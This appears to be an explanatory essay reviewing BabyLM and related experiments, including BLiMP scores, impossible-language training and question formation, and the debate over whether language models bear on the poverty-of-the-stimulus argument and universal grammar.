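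The best-known collection, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, compared its results for models from several studies. These are percentages of correct choices:

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| MiniBERTa, trained on Wikipedia | 73 | 80 |
| ELC-BERT, a 2023 winner | 80 | 85 |
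| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner | 71 or 81 | 86 |
| Two of the 2025 winners, one for each size | 71 | 77 |
| GPT-2, small version | 66 | 75 |

Bazin and colleagues give both figures for GPT-BERT at 10 million words. They treat a score of about 90 as human level, which is roughly how often individual people chose the sentence marked as correct. Combining several people's answers gives 96. The human figures come from 20 people who each judged 335 pairs. People can also judge whether a single sentence is grammatical, which is harder than choosing between two.

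On this test, a network with no built-in grammar gets most of the way to human performance after training on about as many words as a child hears. Much of the learning happens early, since ten times as much text usually adds only five to ten points. The highest-scoring models are less like a human listener than GPT-2, which processes a sentence in order, as a child does, but scores well below them. ELC-BERT fills gaps using the words on both sides, and GPT-BERT combines that with predicting the next word.

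### The 2025 competition

Children hear simple speech before complicated speech, and many entrants have tried to copy this by giving a model easy text first. This ordering was again the most popular approach in 2025, but over the years it hasn't consistently helped. Charpentier and colleagues found that the best entries changed the network's design or what it was trained to do. One winner learns by restoring hidden words, and another divides its work among several smaller networks.

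The 2025 winners' BLiMP scores are lower than GPT-BERT's. The new cap on exposure may partly explain this, and the competition had also added tests of other things, such as whether the same words are difficult for a model and for human readers. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best score on English BLiMP in the 2026 competition was 80.75 per cent by early May, when entries were still coming in.

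Children also learn a lot of their language in conversation, so in 2025 the organisers added a division in which a model could learn from a larger one. In the organisers' own example, the small model continued a text and the larger one, Llama, corrected the continuation's grammar and sense. No entry in this division beat the best models trained only on text, and no model trained on captioned pictures beat the organisers' own example models. These results are some evidence against the idea that a little interaction or exposure to pictures makes up for a lack of text, although corrections from Llama are very different from a parent's attention.

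Charpentier and colleagues also wanted to test the small models by putting instructions in the prompt, but found that training on 100 million words is too little for reliable in-context learning. They cite earlier work in which models developed the necessary mechanisms only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, far more than a child hears.

### Twenty families

Competition text is still mostly not what any one child hears. Feng and colleagues used transcripts from cameras that children aged between six months and three years had worn at home. They trained a separate model for each of 20 English-speaking families, then others on mixtures of families. They tested grammar with minimal pairs made of words that small children know, and tested general knowledge with pairs of plausible and implausible situations. These are average percentages for the small version of GPT-2:

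| Training text | Tokens | Grammar | Everyday knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family, on average | 142,000 | 55.2 | 50.2 |
| The largest family | 726,000 | 58.1 | 50.1 |
| All 20 families | 2.8 million | 67.1 | 50.1 |

Models trained on more transcribed speech from homes improved steadily at grammar, but their scores on tests of world knowledge stayed at chance. Models trained on up to 200 million words of simple dialogue written by GPT-4 improved on both. Feng and colleagues suggest that talk at home may contain too little about the wider world. The transcripts also leave out what everyone in the room could see. A parent who says "careful, it's hot" doesn't need to mention the stove, so a model that gets only the words lacks the most useful information, which is what "it" refers to.

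But even the largest family's transcripts contain only about as many words as a child hears in a month, so the scores near chance are little evidence of what a model could learn from everything said to a three-year-old. Some families' speech also made better training text than similar amounts from others, and variety in vocabulary and sentence structure seemed to matter.

The researchers also tested whether the words that are hard for children are hard for a model. They used parents' reports of which words their children could say to estimate the age at which children typically learn each word, then compared that age with how predictable the word was for the model. The two were related, but the model's probabilities predicted the ages no better than how often each word occurs.

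### Harder grammar and child-like text

BLiMP mostly tests common features of English. Nativists base their argument on rarer ones, and Bazin and colleagues found the models much weaker on those. For example, "Which article did you file without reading?" is grammatical, but "Which article did you file the report without reading?" is not, although few people could say why. A transformer trained on 9.6 million words of conversation with children chose the grammatical version of such sentences only 31 per cent of the time, well below chance. On a set of tests built around poverty-of-the-stimulus examples, GPT-2 scored 69 per cent after training on 50 million words of largely child-appropriate text, and it did hardly better than chance at forming questions.

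Child-like text helped in only some comparisons. On the same tests, GPT-2 scored 65 per cent after training on ten million words of it and 49 per cent after training on ten million words of Wikipedia. On BLiMP, however, training on 4.3 million words of either talk with children or Wikipedia gave 61 per cent.

Bazin and colleagues reason that if a network were a good model of a child, making its input more like a child's should matter. They take the lack of a consistent effect as a sign that models and children work differently. This is the less convincing part of their case because, as they mention, Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little speech addressed to them and still learn to talk. A learner can therefore be indifferent to the kind of speech it gets and still be human. It is easier to accept their more modest conclusion that the BabyLM results neither refute the argument from the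 poverty of the stimulus nor show that anyone needs universal grammar.

### Impossible languages

Chomsky also complained that language models learn too much. No known human language has a rule such as "to make a sentence negative, put 'no' after the third word". Linguists call a language with such rules impossible. If people can't learn these languages naturally and a network can, the two have different inductive biases.

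Julie Kallini and colleagues published the main experiment in 2024. They took BabyLM's 100 million words, made altered copies of the text, and trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on each copy. In some copies they shuffled the words of every sentence, at random or by a fixed rule, and in others they reversed them. In another kind, they replaced the ending of each verb with a marker for singular or plural and put the marker four words later, so that a learner would have to count. The researchers measured how well each model predicted new text in the language it was trained on. All the impossible languages were harder to learn than English.

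Critics replied that these were the wrong comparisons. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, summarise the objections of the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers. The models did worst on randomly shuffled sentences, which have no structure and so aren't a language. For the languages with rules, Bowers found the differences small or absent, and thought that general complexity could explain any that remained.

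The objection about random shuffling is right. Ten different words can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, so choosing the order at random adds up to log₂ 3,628,800, or about 22, bits of uncertainty per sentence, even for a perfect predictor. A poor score then reflects the noise in the text and doesn't measure the learner's bias.

Reversed text makes a fairer comparison. The probability of a sentence is a product that can run in either direction:

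p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(sₙ) × p(sₙ₋₁ | sₙ) × … × p(s₁ | s₂, …, sₙ)

A perfect predictor would therefore find English and backwards English equally easy, so any difference in difficulty must come from the learner. Bolhuis and colleagues cite two later studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which models learned backwards text about as well as ordinary text. They conclude that models can't distinguish possible languages from impossible ones.

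But reversing a sentence keeps its phrases intact. "The boy who is smiling" becomes "smiling is who boy the", which is still a unit with the same parts inside it. A learner that looked for nested phrases would find them in both directions. A rule that places a marker four words after the verb is a better test, because it ignores phrases and adds almost no noise. English had a small advantage in that test.

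In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) defend the experiment, which they helped run. They claim that networks have biases that suit language, such as a preference for using nearby words to predict one another, and that these may be useful for other things too. They never claimed that networks can learn only human languages.

The evidence about people is also not clear enough to support the argument. In a 2003 study, Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught adults some real rules of Italian and some impossible ones. Bolhuis and colleagues cite it because brain scans showed that a network including Broca's area, which is important for language, responded differently to the impossible rules. Futrell and Mahowald cite the same study because the adults learned the impossible rules about as quickly and accurately as the real ones. The adults may have used general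 intelligence to work out the impossible rules as a puzzle. A child might not be able to do that, but nobody can test this by raising a child on an impossible language.

### Which "is" moves

Question formation allows a more direct test of bias. Researchers train a network to form questions only from sentences such as "The boy is tall", for which the linear and hierarchical rules give the same question. They then give it "The boy who is smiling is tall" and see which "is" it moves. Since both rules fit the training examples, its choice reflects its own bias.

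In 2018 Tom McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time, to turn statements into questions. As Futrell and Mahowald recount, the networks learned the word-order shortcut. In 2025 Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same examples but had transformers predict every word of the statement as well as the question. The transformers learned the hierarchical rule.

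The examples of questions were as ambiguous as before, so the extra evidence must have come from the statements. To predict "are" after "The boys who like the dog", a network must connect the verb with "boys" and ignore "dog". A grammar with nested phrases explains all such sentences more compactly than one based on word order, and once a learner has it, the hierarchical rule for questions is the natural choice. The decisive evidence may therefore be spread across sentences that aren't questions, which challenges the poverty argument's focus on questions.

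However, Ahuja and colleagues did not train their networks on speech to children. When Aditya Yedetore and colleagues did so in 2023, using 9.6 million words, a transformer followed the hierarchical rule in only 26 per cent of test cases and a recurrent network in 15 per cent. So a general-purpose network can learn the rule from indirect evidence, but it has yet to do so from a realistic sample of what children hear.

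### Are language models any use to linguists?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers debated these issues in the journal Behavioral and Brain Sciences. The linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argued in an article that language models don't replace linguistic theories but can help linguists understand something about how language is learned. Other researchers replied, and Futrell and Mahowald answered them in April 2026.

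Bolhuis and colleagues call language models "useless for linguistics". On their view, human language is a system inside the mind that builds hierarchical structures of thought, and strings of words are only its outward form. Language models analyse the strings, as Andrey Markov did in 1913 when he counted how vowels and consonants alternate in Pushkin's poetry. They add that children go through stages when they use structures that the adults around them never use, and that nothing similar happens when a model is trained. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, whereas one data centre in Memphis needs 70 megawatts.

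Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, defends the models by asking what language is for. Critics had faulted ChatGPT because it couldn't draw a correct tree diagram for "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John". Lupyan answers that his five-year-old can't either, yet is a highly competent speaker. He argues that if a model uses language well but doesn't fit a theory of syntax, "so much the worse" for the theory. He also reports that models fresh from pretraining seem unable to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, but gain this ability after a little fine-tuning on examples unrelated to grammar. Judging grammaticality may therefore be a separate ability from writing grammatically.

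Futrell and Mahowald aim their main reply at an argument they call the String Statistics Strawman. It goes roughly like this:

1. Language is a system that generates sentences from structures.
2. Language models, like Markov's, learn statistics from strings of words.
3. Chomsky showed in 1957 that such statistics can't capture language.
4. So language models don't capture language.

Chomsky criticised simple models that predict a word from the few words before it. The conclusion follows only if a system that learns from strings can represent only strings. Children learn from a stream of sound, and nobody infers that they can represent only sound. Probabilities are also compatible with hierarchy, since linguists have long worked with grammars that build nested phrases and give each a probability. Experiments, including interventions on a network's activations, are needed to determine whether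 it has learned such structure. Futrell and Mahowald think these experiments have found hierarchical structure, but they accept that the networks sometimes analyse sentences wrongly and don't always generalise as people do.

This seems a good answer to the claim that a probabilistic model could never have a grammar. They also fairly point out that linguists mostly study small models, which cost about 36 cents in electricity to train at home. But neither point answers the complaint about stages of development. Futrell and Mahowald grant that models may not learn in the same stages as children, and hope that models with better training will come closer. Lupyan's defence doesn't answer the complaint either, since someone can use a language well however they learned it.

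Much of the dispute is about whether neural networks are "useless" to linguists. A network that learns differently from a child can't explain how children learn, but it can still refute the claim that no learner could learn a language without a particular piece of innate grammar. Linguists have often made such claims, so they have a reason to care what networks can do.

### What can be learned and how children learn it

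The claim that a learner can acquire a human language without innate grammar is easy to confuse with the claim that children do acquire it that way.

Large language models are strong evidence for the first claim if the learner may read trillions of words. The evidence is incomplete if the learner gets only as many words as a child does, because small models handle subject-verb agreement much better than complicated questions. Engineers also tried many network designs on language and kept those that worked, so this selection may have made networks somewhat suited to language, as nativists think evolution did with humans. That would still constrain the learner much less than a universal grammar that rules out most languages from the start.

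Even a perfect BabyLM would leave the second claim open. Futrell and Mahowald borrow an example from one of their critics: sharks find prey by sensing electric fields, and dolphins by listening for echoes. Studying sharks would show that an animal can hunt without echoes, but not that dolphins hunt that way. To connect a model with children, researchers would need to find that it makes the same mistakes, learns things in the same order, or reacts the same way when its input changes. The failures of small models are also inconclusive, because children have eyes, hands and people who answer them, and any of these might explain what nativists attribute to universal grammar.

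Models are most useful for testing individual premises. Kanishka Misra and Mahowald did this in 2024 with phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which "a" oddly goes with a plural. They removed every such phrase from a BabyLM-sized collection of text and trained a model on the rest. The model still tended to score the correct form higher than scrambled versions, apparently because it had learned from related phrases such as "a few days". So even if children never hear a construction, linguists can't assume that they have no evidence about it. Only experiments with children can establish whether they use that evidence.
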